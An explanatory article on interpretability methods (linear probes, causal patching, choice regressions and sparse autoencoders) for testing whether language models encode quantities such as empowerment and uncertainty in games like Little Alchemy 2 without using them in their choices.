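# Using sparse autoencoders to test whether a language model represents a quantity it fails to use in its decisions

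## What it means to represent a quantity without using it

A language model produces text by computing long lists of numbers, which often contain information that would help the model choose well but isn't reflected in its choices. Researchers can test for this mismatch with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits the numbers into parts that are easier to interpret. They check whether any part tracks a given quantity and whether the model's choices depend on that quantity. Then they alter the part and see whether the choices change.

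The video game Little Alchemy 2 provides a simple example. A player starts with water, fire, earth and air and combines elements two at a time to discover new ones. Some elements lead to many more discoveries than others. "Human" leads to 83 new elements, while "alien" leads to only one. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) measured how strongly this property, which they call empowerment, influences the choices of people and language models. For most of the models, the weight on empowerment was near zero, well below the weight for people.

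A model trained on a vast amount of text presumably has some grasp that humans have more to do with other things than aliens do, yet it doesn't choose "human". We can't tell from its moves alone whether it never works out this quantity while it plays, or represents the quantity but bases its choice on something else.

### From text to choice

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the game, the input contains the rules, the elements found so far and the record of earlier trials. Each token gets a vector, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it back to the vector. This running vector is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is called an activation. In Llama 3.1 70B, one of the models that played the game,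 an activation has 8,192 numbers. Attention, a mechanism inside each layer, carries information from earlier tokens to later ones.

After the last layer the model multiplies the final token's vector by a large matrix, which yields one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

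Here z_i is the logit of token i, and T, the temperature, sets how random the draw is. If the logit for "human" is one higher than the logit for "alien" and T is 1, the model picks "human" about 2.7 times as often as "alien". Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so a common measure of a choice between two answers is the logit margin, one logit minus the other.

Everything that affects the pick has to pass through that final token. For this reason, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) reads its models' activations there. If a fact is represented in the activation of the word "human" thirty lines earlier, but attention never carries it forward, it has no effect on the next token.

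To find out what an activation holds, researchers train a linear probe. They choose a target quantity, which is a variable computed outside the model, and run the frozen model on many inputs for which they know the quantity's value. They record the activation h for each input and fit weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b predicts the quantity. (For labels such as yes and no, they feed the weighted sum to a classifier.) Then they test the predictions on inputs they did not use for fitting.

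A probe might compute a quantity itself instead of reading it from the model's activations. To check this, Sobotka and colleagues trained an equally simple predictor on the raw facts in the prompt. One quantity they tested was the Nash equilibrium of a game, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. The predictor trained on the raw facts stayed near chance, while the probe on the activations did substantially better than guessing, so the model had done at least part of the computation.

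Success also has a precise meaning in information theory. Write H(Z) for the uncertainty about a quantity Z and H(Z | h) for what remains once the activation is known. The information that the activations carry about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Harding (2023) explains in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that a probe's expected loss can never fall below H(Z | h), so a low loss guarantees a high I(Z; h). A probe's failure does not show that the information is absent, since it may be present in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract. Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is available, and *What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses that probing does not test causal use.

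### Four combinations

A model encodes a quantity when some simple method can recover it from the activations. It uses the quantity when changing the encoded value, with other things held fixed, changes the model's choice. A model can encode a quantity without using it, and it can also use a quantity that simple methods fail to recover.

| | What the choices look like | What happens when researchers edit the activations |
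|---|---|---|
| Encoded and used | They vary with the quantity | Choices shift in the predicted direction |
| Encoded, not used | They ignore the quantity, or follow it only through something correlated with it | A probe's reading changes and the choices stay put |
| Not encoded, but used | They vary with the quantity although probes recover little of it | Swapping in a whole activation from another run shifts the choices |
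| Neither | They ignore the quantity | There is no encoded value to edit; supplying the quantity from outside may still help |

A model can use a quantity that is not "encoded", because "encoded" only means recoverable by a simple method, and later layers can use more complex ones. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both use without encoding and encoding without use in one network, a transformer that counts shapes in images and whose tokens are patches of the picture. They copied activations from a run on a two-object image into a run on a one-object image. In the middle layers, copying the activation of an object present in both images changed the count from one to two, although probes read the count poorly from such patches. In the final layers, probes read the count from the same kind of patch with over 90% accuracy, but copying its activation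 had no effect.

Their network also has a summary token from which it reads its answer. By the middle layers a probe could read the count from that token with about 90% accuracy, yet swapping the token's activation at that depth did not change the answer. Huang and Chang suggest, tentatively, that attention was still writing into the token, which would weaken the effect of the swap. If swapping an activation at one layer and one token has no effect, this shows that the model does not use that copy of the information there, but it may be relying on another copy. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that when experimenters disable some components of a network, later ones can partly compensate, so a small effect may understate how much the intact model relied on the disabled components.

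A single probe can draw on both features that affect a language model's answers and features that hardly do. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and used a sparse autoencoder to break a probe for truth in the model into features. Removing 16 features that mattered to both the probe and the model's logit margin flipped 13% of the answers, and removing a larger set flipped up to 27%. Removing 16 features that mattered mainly to the probe flipped 6%, compared with 1% for random features. The probe therefore drew much of its reading from features that hardly affected the answers.

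Use comes in degrees, then. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) expresses the degree as a ratio, where V is the truth, H the hidden state and Y the model's answer:

η = I(V; Y) / I(V; H)

A ratio near zero means that the state carries an answer missing from the output. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a toy example. Let the right answer Z be 0 or 1 with equal chance, let the hidden state equal Z, and let the two logits be 0 and Z − 2. The second logit is then −2 when Z is 0 and −1 when Z is 1, so the right answer can always be read from it. But it is always lower than the first logit, so a model that picks the higher one answers 0 every time, and η is zero.

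If the same model samples its answer at temperature 1, changing Z from 0 to 1 raises the chance of answering 1 from about 12% to about 27%. The information is therefore weakly used under sampling but unused under the other way of picking an answer, so a study has to state which it measured. The ratio is also only a correlation, so two quantities that rise and fall together will both score well even if only one of them affects the answer.

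### Why the diagnosis matters

A model that lacks a piece of information needs to get it from the prompt, further training or a tool. If the model already represents the information but doesn't use it, supplying it in these ways may not help.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three faults that can produce the same bad move. The agent may be wrong about the state of the world, it may prefer the wrong outcome, or its move may not follow from what it correctly believes. The agent in the study, the open model gpt-oss-20b, had to cross a small text maze with a key and a locked door. In three failures the paper describes, the model correctly reported that its chosen direction was blocked and still made the move. The reports came from separate queries, so they do not prove that the model had this information available when it moved.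 Still, a more accurate picture of the maze probably would not have prevented these failures.

Sometimes a small correction is enough to use the quantity. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model that answered YES to every question about whether a case was valid, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. Its YES−NO logit margin ranked valid cases above invalid ones quite well (0.887, where 0.5 is guessing), but every margin was on the YES side of zero. Replacing zero with a fitted threshold raised accuracy to 81% without retraining the model or giving it new knowledge.

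Moving a threshold works only if the information reaches the logits. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) therefore adds a third measurement between the probe and the model's behaviour, applying the model's own output matrix to the hidden state. The tests included subject control sentences such as "Ann promised Bob to leave", where one must work out who is leaving. In a 14-billion-parameter model, the probe scored 1.000, while the output matrix and the model's behaviour both scored 0.792. The shortfall already appears at the output matrix, so moving a threshold looks much less promising here.

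Stating the information in the prompt does not always help either. Sobotka and colleagues calculated that acting optimally on the beliefs they decoded would have improved payoffs in about 95% of games, but the models did not play consistently better when they wrote those beliefs into the prompt.

### Whether an unused state represents anything

Many papers use "represented" where the table uses "encoded", and some philosophers would object. Harding notes that machine-learning writers often call any internal state a representation. The sense that helps explain behaviour is stronger. In Harding's account, a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information for its task, and if the pattern can in principle misrepresent the property. Harding offers these criteria as building blocks rather than a strict definition. Taken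 at face value, they make "represented but unused" a contradiction, because the second criterion requires use.

Harding treats use as a counterfactual claim that performance should drop if the information about a property in an activation is reduced and the activation is otherwise unchanged. Reducing the information is hard because nobody knows exactly how the later layers decode the property, so the experimenter has to reduce it as measured by every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers. Leaving the rest of the activation unchanged is hard because the same numbers also encode other properties, which an imprecise edit will damage.

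Neuroscientists had this argument earlier. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) reject what they call the decoder's dictum, the inference that if a classifier can decode information from brain activity, the activity probably represents that information. They argue that linear classifiers will exploit any difference between conditions, including ones the brain doesn't use. In one brain-scanning study, a classifier decoded the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex but only 65% from a region that specialises in motion. Decoding can also miss information that is present, as when scans of macaques did not reveal face identity in areas where single-cell recordings show it strongly.

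Some of these problems are specific to brain scanners, which combine signals from many cells. In an open language model, researchers can read every internal value exactly and overwrite it. But a probe trained on those values will still use any pattern that helps it predict the quantity, including patterns that the model's next layer may not use.

Some researchers don't think a state has to be used to count as a representation. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026, *Use and usability*) distinguish representation as information, as usable information and as information in actual use, and they decline to rank the three. A state can hold relevant information in an easily read format and play no causal part in behaviour. They write that whether such a state counts as a representation depends on whom you ask.

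*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding's criteria tie representation to a particular task, which makes them less general. This is a serious objection here, because a model might ignore empowerment while playing a game but use it when asked directly which element has more uses. On the task-relative view, the same kind of activation would represent empowerment when the model answers the question but not when it plays. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain a state's content by its function, which depends partly on the downstream systems that use it. Such a theory could allow a state with a history of successful use to keep its content even when the model isn't using it.

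Experimenters can proceed without settling what counts as representation. From here on, "encoded" means only that a simple method can recover the quantity from the model's activations, and "used" means that the quantity causally affects the model's decisions. "Represented but not used" means encoded but not used, and implies nothing about whether the model believes anything.

### The test in order

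Hu and colleagues distinguish between whether information is present in a model, whether it enters the computation, and what role a component plays in that computation. They expect researchers to revisit these questions as evidence comes in.

1. Define the target quantity outside the model and compute its value for every option.
2. Measure how far the model's choices depend on that quantity once other influences are accounted for.
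3. Record the model's activations as it chooses, and split them into sparse features.
4. Look for features that track the quantity on fresh data, and compare them with what chance or a simpler method would find.
5. Remove or force those features during a run, and check whether choices shift while the model otherwise keeps working.
6. If the quantity is encoded and the choices still ignore it, trace where between the activation and the logits its influence disappears.

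## Defining the quantity and measuring its effect on choices

The first two steps of the test do not use the model's activations. The options' values have to come from outside the model, because a value read from its activations would be certain to match them. Researchers calculate some values from the history of play using a formula. They get others from a reference agent that learns from the same history as the model, or from a separately trained predictor.

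### Uncertainty from a formula

Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023), in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, analysed 4.7 million combinations that 29,493 people tried in Little Alchemy 2. They scored the uncertainty of an element as

U = √(log T / (t + 1))

Here T is the number of trials so far, t is the number of times the player has chosen the element, and log is the natural logarithm. At trial 100, log T is about 4.61. An element the player has never chosen scores √4.61 = 2.15, and one the player has chosen nine times scores √(4.61/10) = 0.68. A combination's score is the sum of its two elements' scores, so combining these two elements gives a score of about 2.8.

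The formula does not take outcomes into account, so an unused element scores 2.15 even if the player could guess everything it makes. As the game goes on, the log T term raises all the scores by the same factor, so the ranking of elements within any one trial depends only on how often the player has used each one.

### Uncertainty from a reference agent

When choices earn rewards, researchers can do better than counting. In a bandit task, the player repeatedly chooses between "arms" whose average payoffs are unknown, as with a row of slot machines. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, used a Kalman filter as the reference agent for such tasks. For each arm the filter keeps an estimate Q of the average payoff and a standard deviation S. After a payoff r, it moves Q towards r by the fraction

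κ = S² / (S² + σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the payoffs around their average. In the two-armed version of the task, the arms' averages are drawn from a distribution with mean 0 and variance 100, and σ² is 10. For a filter that starts from these facts, κ is 100/110, or 0.91, on the first pull. A payoff of 11 moves Q from 0 to 10 and cuts S from 10 to about 3. The other arm keeps its S of 10, so it is now the uncertain one. Other studies use Q-learning, a simpler agent that tracks only the expected reward of each action.

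When there are thousands of options, the reference agent also has to generalise from one to another. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five language models choose batches of experiments to run next, such as tests of particular protein variants or reaction conditions. Their reference was a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an untested candidate's result from the results of similar tested ones and attaches a standard deviation to each prediction. They refitted it at every step and used the same Gaussian process for all the language models so that the results were comparable.

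### Empowerment from a trained predictor

Empowerment has no place in an ordinary bandit task, because pulling one arm doesn't create new arms. In the alchemy game, the values of 83 for "human" and 1 for "alien" come from the game's full rules. But someone who has never combined clay with life doesn't know that the result is a human. At best they have an expectation, which Brändle and colleagues wrote as

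E(A + B) = P(A + B works) × Σᵢ P(result is i) × E(i)

The first term is the probability that the combination makes anything. The sum is over all 720 elements, with the probability of getting each one multiplied by that element's own empowerment. Suppose a player thinks clay and life have an 80% chance of working, and that if they do, the result is a human with probability 0.7 and an alien with probability 0.3. The combination's empowerment is then 0.8 × (0.7 × 83 + 0.3 × 1), or about 47.

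To estimate these probabilities, Brändle and colleagues started with fastText, a program that represents each word as 300 numbers based on how people use it in text. They joined the numbers for the two elements and trained one small neural network to predict whether the combination works and another to predict what it makes. The game has 259,560 possible combinations, of which only 3,452 work. They split the possible combinations into ten parts and rotated which parts the networks trained on, so that each prediction they used came from a network that had not trained on that combination. To get E(i), they counted the distinct results of combinations whose predicted chance of working was at least a half.

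The resulting values correlated at 0.83 with those from the game's true rules. The networks probably capture more of the designer's habits than a new player knows, because they were trained on the game's own combinations. However, the researchers report that the networks' predictions also matched people's intuitions in separate experiments.

Pan and colleagues reused these values for language models and added an update during play. If a combination produces something new, they increase the empowerment of its elements by a multiplicative factor. If the combination fails, they reduce that empowerment slightly, and if the combination repeats an earlier success, they leave it unchanged.

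### Regressing choices on the quantities

With a number for every option, a regression can estimate how much each quantity affects the choice. Brändle and colleagues took each combination a player chose and drew one at random that the player could have chosen but didn't. For each pair they calculated the difference in empowerment, ΔE, and in uncertainty, ΔU, and fitted a logistic regression. Leaving out its terms for trial number, the model is

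P(choosing A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w_E ΔE + w_U ΔU)))

The researcher wants to know the weights w_E and w_U. For people, these were 0.38 for empowerment and 0.22 for uncertainty. A weight of 0.38 means that when two combinations are equally uncertain, people choose the one that is one unit higher in empowerment, on the regression's scale, about 59% of the time.

Other studies set up the comparison differently. Pan and colleagues label each element as chosen or not chosen and sample equal numbers of both. They then predict the label from trial number, uncertainty and empowerment, fitting separate weights for each run. Akke and colleagues compare each chosen experiment with 64 random experiments that the model did not choose.

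The table uses an invented example to show what the size of a weight means. It gives a model's chance of picking the more empowering of two options that differ only in empowerment.

| Weight on empowerment | Options differ by 0.1 units | Options differ by 2 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.05 | 50.1% | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 51.2% | 73.1% |
| 1 | 52.5% | 88.1% |

With a weight of 0.05, even a large advantage in empowerment hardly affects the choice, and the weight is hard to distinguish from zero. Over 500 choices, the standard error of the observed percentage is about 2.2 points, so 52.5% would not stand out from 50%. The difference reaches twice the standard error at about 1,600 choices. A study that reports a weight near zero should therefore also report how large a weight it could have missed.

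Weights also shrink when the player chooses more erratically. One of Zhang and colleagues' models gives each arm the value β(Q + φS), where φ is the worth of a unit of uncertainty in points of reward and β is how consistently the player picks the better arm. They based their values on human players, setting φ to 0.879 and β to 0.168, so the weight on uncertainty, βφ, is about 0.15. A player with the same φ but half the β has half the weight, although it trades reward against uncertainty in the same way. Erratic choice is therefore a good explanation for a near-zero weight on empowerment if all the model's weights are near zero, but a poor one if its weight on some other quantity is large.

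Choices can also depend on factors the study isn't meant to measure. The choice model in *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) includes a term for preferring one side of the screen. The equivalent for language models is a preference based on the order or names of the options. Akke and colleagues shuffled the order between runs to keep it from affecting the results.

### When a weight near zero is misleading

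Inferring from a near-zero weight that the model doesn't use the quantity can fail in several ways, even with plenty of data. Pan and colleagues make roughly this inference when they conclude from near-zero weights that most of their language models rarely use empowerment.

The quantity may be correlated with another predictor in the regression. For example, a combination that doesn't work can't lead to further combinations, so empowerment and the chance of success tend to rise together, and a player who cares about one will seem to care about the other. When two predictors correlate at 0.9, the standard errors of their weights are about 2.3 times as large as they would be if the two were uncorrelated, so the regression may give most of the weight to the wrong one.

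Brändle and colleagues dealt with this by comparing each combination a player chose with another that would have had the same result, whether success or failure. Success could then no longer explain the choice, and the weight on empowerment (now calculated from the true rules) was 0.08. That is still clearly above zero, but the drop from 0.38 suggests that much of the original weight came from people wanting their combinations to work.

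A quantity's effect on choices is hard to measure when the options hardly differ in it. At the start of the alchemy game, all ten possible combinations work, so the chance of success can't explain any choice. In the table's bottom row, the true weight is 1, but if the options only ever differ by 0.1 units, the model picks the better one 52.5% of the time, which 500 choices can't distinguish from guessing. This problem matters most for weak models, which may get few chances to show a preference for empowerment. Llama 3.1 8B discovered nine elements on average, which offer 45 combinations, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1 discovered 177, which offer 15,753.

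Akke and colleagues had the same problem with total uncertainty, which hardly changed because their models could test only a small part of each search space. They dropped it from the regression and accepted that they might not be able to distinguish UCB, which adds a bonus for uncertain options, from Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible value for each option at random and picks the best.

### Quantities built from past choices

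The uncertainty score is calculated from a count of past choices, so any habit of repeating choices will show up as a dislike of uncertainty. Suppose a player ignores uncertainty but repeats its last element four times out of five. At trial 100, it chooses between an element it has never used and one it has used nine times, including on the previous trial. The unused element's uncertainty score is 1.47 higher, but the player picks it only 20% of the time. A regression on uncertainty alone would give uncertainty a weight of log(0.2/0.8) / 1.47, or −0.94.

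If the same player also has a real preference for uncertainty, with a weight of +0.94, the habit and the preference cancel out. The player then picks each element half the time, and the regression gives uncertainty a weight of zero even though it strongly affects every choice.

The usual remedy is to add a term for the habit to the regression. In *Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making*, Chakroun, Mathar and colleagues (2020) compared several models of how 31 men chose among four arms, and the best one had both an uncertainty bonus and a bonus for repeating the last choice. Tuzsus, Brands and colleagues (2024) report in *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners* that leaving the habit out can lower the estimated uncertainty bonus, even below zero. They also trained neural networks on the same task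 and found that the networks' habits depended on choices before the last one more than people's did, so a term for the last choice alone may not be enough for a machine.

Brändle and colleagues found that people playing the alchemy game strongly preferred elements they had used recently, with a weight of 1.76 on recency. Part of this preference came from the interface, which leaves the elements of a failed attempt on the screen, but the weight was still 0.68 in a version without that feature. Adding recency to the original regression left the weight on empowerment at 0.40, so the preference for recent elements wasn't hiding or creating the effect of empowerment on people's choices.

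The regression that Pan and colleagues describe has no term for recent use of an element. Each failure lowers the updated empowerment values of the elements involved, so the regression would underestimate how much empowerment affects the choices of a model that keeps returning to elements that have just failed.

Akke and colleagues tested the effect of history experimentally. Their language models appeared to avoid uncertainty, although they mentioned exploring in 92% of their reasoning traces. The models' choices clustered around experiments already listed in the prompt, where the Gaussian process is most certain. When the researchers removed this list from the prompt of models that also had a statistical tool, the weight on uncertainty rose to about the level of Thompson sampling. Some of that increase may come from the tool, which can rank candidates by formulas that reward uncertainty.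 Still, the original weight was at least partly an effect of the prompt, so it can't be read as a settled preference.

### When the formula is wrong

A model might represent a version of the quantity that differs from the researcher's. With a single standardized predictor, the estimated weight shrinks roughly in proportion to the correlation between the two versions. At a correlation of 0.83, the weight is only about a sixth smaller, but at 0.2 it is four-fifths smaller, which can make a strong influence look weak.

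An estimated effect often has the right direction even when the formula is wrong. *Signatures of Perseveration and Heuristic-Based Directed Exploration* reports that a Kalman filter described people's choices in a two-stage decision task no better than simpler learning did, yet the estimated uncertainty bonuses were generally above zero. Zhang and colleagues fitted their choice model to algorithms whose workings they knew. They correctly estimated a large uncertainty bonus for UCB, even though UCB calculates uncertainty differently from their model. But when they increased UCB's own exploration setting, the estimate of β fell, which in their model means more random choice. All three algorithms also appeared to have a tendency to repeat choices, although none was built with one. Individual weights therefore describe behaviour roughly and may not correspond to separate parts of the mechanism.

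A formula can also describe the game correctly without reflecting what the player knows. Brändle and colleagues built a version of the game called Tiny Pixels, which kept the same rules but used scrambled pictures and made-up names such as "Vode" and "Phrime". The weight on empowerment was −0.05 in Tiny Pixels, compared with 0.30 in a version with normal names. Tiny Pixels players had no way of knowing empowerment, but a weight near zero could also come from players who knew it and ignored it. The test therefore also has to examine the model's activations.

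### Comparing two different scores

Researchers can create an apparent gap between what a model encodes and what it does by using different metrics for the two. They often score probes with a ranking metric such as AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, and behaviour with accuracy, the share of correct answers. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while accuracy also depends on the model's threshold for answering yes.

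The model that answered YES to every question had an accuracy of 50%, although its YES−NO margins had an AUROC of 0.887. A probe with the same AUROC on the same cases would rank them no better than those margins did, even though it would seem far more informative than the model's answers.

AUROC and accuracy differ even when the threshold is ideal. If the scores for true and false statements follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.887 corresponds to a best possible accuracy of about 80%. Subtracting one from the other would therefore show a gap of about eight points even if the internal signal and the model's output separated true from false statements equally well. Comparing a simple correlation between empowerment and a unit inside the model with a regression weight is also misleading, because only the regression weight holds other quantities fixed. A fair comparison applies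 the same measure to both the internal signal and the model's output.

Measurement noise can also produce a false result. Akke and colleagues tested whether their models overreact to new data. A rational agent can't predict the direction of its next change in belief, so its changes should be unrelated to its current beliefs. But if a noisy measurement puts a belief too high at one step, the next measurement will probably be lower, and the agent will seem to have corrected itself. When they added such noise to the beliefs of a simulated, perfectly rational agent, the standard method gave a slope of −0.035, which counts as overreaction. After they corrected for the noise, the slope was 0.002, indistinguishable from zero.

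## Splitting hidden activations into sparse features

Once researchers know how strongly a quantity affects a model's choices, they can look for it in the model's activations. The simplest method, finding a single neuron (one unit of the network) whose output tracks the quantity, often fails because many neurons respond to several unrelated properties. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

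The usual explanation is superposition. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature has its own direction, a fixed pattern across many neurons. The network adds more of that pattern to the activation when the feature is stronger. The patterns overlap, but the overlap causes little interference as long as few features are present at once.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers and the model represents three features, with these directions:

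d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

At strength 2, feature 1 gives the activation (2, 0), feature 2 gives (−1, 1.73) and feature 3 gives (−1, −1.73). All three features affect the first number, and a value of −1 could come from either feature 2 or feature 3.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover these directions from examples. Researchers run the model on many inputs and save its activation x at a chosen layer and chosen tokens. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, gives each latent a score and turns the scores into latent values:

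f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

W_enc is a matrix with one row per latent, and b_enc holds one constant per latent. ReLU is the nonlinearity, which replaces negative scores with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one latent's direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's value, adds up the results and adds the constants b_dec to get x̂. Training adjusts the matrices and constants to bring x̂ closer to x.

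In the toy case, the SAE has three latents and all the constants are zero. The three true directions are both the rows of W_enc and the columns of W_dec.

| Features present | Activation | Scores | Latents | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 at strength 2 | (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0 |
| Feature 2 at strength 2 | (−1, 1.73) | −1, 2, −1 | 0, 2, 0 | (−1, 1.73) | 0 |
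| Feature 1 at 2, feature 2 at 1 | (1.5, 0.87) | 1.5, 0, −1.5 | 1.5, 0, 0 | (1.5, 0) | 0.75 |

When a feature occurs alone, exactly one latent is active, and it has the right value. In the last row, feature 2 raises its own latent's score by 1, but feature 1 lowers that score by 1 because the two directions partly oppose each other. The SAE therefore misses feature 2 and underestimates feature 1. With thousands of numbers per activation, directions can be almost perpendicular, so each pair of features interferes much less.

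A real SAE has to learn the directions, which it does by minimising a loss. Pan and colleagues used this one, averaging the error over the training examples:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ ‖dⱼ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the activation and its reconstruction. The second term is the sparsity penalty, where fⱼ is the value of latent j, ‖dⱼ‖ is the length of its direction and λ is the sparsity weight. Without the factor ‖dⱼ‖, an SAE could reduce the penalty by shrinking its latent values and lengthening its directions. Other designs prevent this by fixing every direction's length at 1.

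The penalty is needed because many sets of latents can rebuild the same activation. The three toy directions add up to zero, so latents of 3, 1 and 1 rebuild (2, 0) just as well as 2, 0 and 0. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.5 for the first set and 0.2 for the second, so training favours the second, which has only one active latent.

The penalty also has an unwanted effect called shrinkage. If the first latent has value a and the others are zero, the loss is (2 − a)² + 0.1a, which is lowest at a = 1.95 instead of the true strength of 2. In general, the penalty lowers an isolated latent by λ/2, and a feature weaker than λ/2 disappears. The autoencoder can therefore miss a weakly encoded quantity.

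### TopK and JumpReLU

Newer SAEs separate choosing which latents are active from estimating how strong they are. A TopK SAE keeps the K highest scores and sets the others to zero. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold θ for each latent, keeps scores above it unchanged and sets scores below it to zero. Its sparsity penalty usually depends on how many latents are active, not on how strong they are.

Suppose four latents score 2.0, 0.4, 0.3 and −1.0. ReLU keeps the first three, TopK with K = 2 keeps the first two, and JumpReLU with every threshold at 0.5 keeps only the first. If the scores are instead 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, TopK still keeps two, while JumpReLU keeps all four.

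A TopK SAE keeps only the K highest-scoring latents active, so a latent can switch off even when its own score has barely changed. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often latents switch off when a text is reworded without changing its meaning, in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*. They trained SAEs on GPT-2, a small early language model, and studied rare latents, those active on 0.5% to 5% of activations. With K at 32, a rare latent that was active on the original text stayed active on the paraphrase 64.5% of the time. With K at 128, this fell to 49.7%, although reconstruction improved. The number of latents in the SAE made little difference.

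Latents whose scores were just above the cutoff were the most likely to switch off. Some rare latents may encode wording, which a paraphrase is supposed to change, but that wouldn't explain why the losses grow with K. If a latent tracks uncertainty in one version of a game prompt but switches off in another, researchers should check whether its score was close to the cutoff before concluding that the model has stopped encoding uncertainty.

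### Where to record activations

An SAE can only find information that is in the activations it receives, so it matters which token those activations are recorded at. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama 3 70B learns from rewards described in its prompt. In a game where the model picked left or right to earn points, they recorded activations at the word "pick", just before each choice. In another task, where the model predicted the next word in a list, they always recorded at the comma so that differences between activations could not come from recording at different tokens.

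Pan and colleagues instead recorded activations for the elements available on each trial. This suits empowerment and uncertainty, which have a separate value for each element. But in models like Llama, an activation can only reflect text up to its own token. If a prompt lists the elements before the record of past trials, the activation at an element's name can't reflect how often the player used that element in those trials. Even a quantity that is encoded at the element's name may not reach the final token.

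The choice of layer matters too, and both studies trained a separate SAE for every layer. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs at three places in each layer of Google's Gemma 3 models: the output of attention, the output of the MLP (the layer's other main component) and the residual stream after both. They note that a feature may be spread over several layers, in which case an SAE trained on one layer captures only part of it. They therefore also released "crosscoders", which rebuild the activations of several layers from one shared set of latents.

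### How many latents, and how sparse

Superposition implies that an SAE should have many more latents than the activation has numbers. McDougall and colleagues' SAEs have from about 16,000 to a million latents. In the two Llama studies, Pan and colleagues used 8,192 latents for activations of 8,192 numbers, and Demircan and colleagues used either 8,192 or 16,384. These smaller SAEs may be enough for a single game, which involves far fewer features than general text.

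A larger SAE can find features that a smaller one misses, but it may also split a broad feature into several narrow ones. A continuous quantity may therefore be spread over many latents.

A small SAE also depends heavily on its sparsity penalty. If it has as many latents as the activation has numbers, only the penalty discourages a solution that copies each number into its own latent, adds a large constant to keep the latent positive, and subtracts the constant in the decoder. This solution would reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the latents would be no easier to interpret than the original numbers.

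Pan and colleagues set the sparsity weight to one millionth because higher values greatly increased the reconstruction error. The weight's effect depends on how large the activations are, so a small value doesn't necessarily mean a weak penalty. If every activation doubles, the squared error grows fourfold while the penalty only doubles, so the weight has to double to have the same effect. The number of active latents is a better measure of how sparse an SAE is.

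Activation sizes can differ by orders of magnitude between layers, so McDougall and colleagues rescaled them before training. Demircan and colleagues also rescaled theirs. Pan and colleagues used the same sparsity penalty weight at every layer and don't describe any rescaling. If they didn't rescale, the penalty was relatively stronger in layers with small activations, so some of the differences they found between layers could come from the SAEs.

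### General text or the task's own data

Researchers can train an SAE on activations from general text or from the task they are studying. An SAE trained on general text can be reused for many tasks, and its latents don't depend on the researcher's hypothesis. But a latent reduces the training loss only when its feature occurs, and a quantity that matters in one game may be so rare in general text that the SAE never learns a latent for it.

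With task data, researchers can make sure the quantity varies. Demircan and colleagues were looking for prediction errors, the differences between what a learner expects and what happens. They therefore included versions of their game in which the rewards or the effects of actions changed halfway through, which produces large prediction errors. Their SAEs are specific to each task, which they list as a limitation. They suggest training on many learning tasks at once, or starting from an SAE trained on general text and training it further on task data.

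An SAE trained on a small dataset can overfit. For the left-or-right game, Demircan and colleagues trained each SAE on 18,000 activations, which contain about 147 million numbers. An SAE with 16,384 latents has about 268 million weights, so it could learn accidental patterns in its training data. A latent that seems to track a quantity therefore needs testing on activations from new games.

The training objective can also make a quantity harder to find. McDougall and colleagues gave some of their SAEs extra training with a loss that also compares the model's predictions before and after the reconstruction replaces the activation. This favours latents that affect the model's output, which is an advantage for most purposes. But a quantity that the model encodes without using has little effect on its output, so this training puts less weight on keeping it than ordinary reconstruction error does,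 which treats used and unused information alike.

### Features that persist across tokens

Uncertainty in the alchemy game depends on choices made over hundreds of trials, so a latent that represents it must reflect much more than the current word. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard SAEs favour shallow features tied to particular tokens, such as "The" at the start of a sentence. The paper attributes this to training that treats each token as an independent example, although a text's meaning usually changes slowly between tokens.

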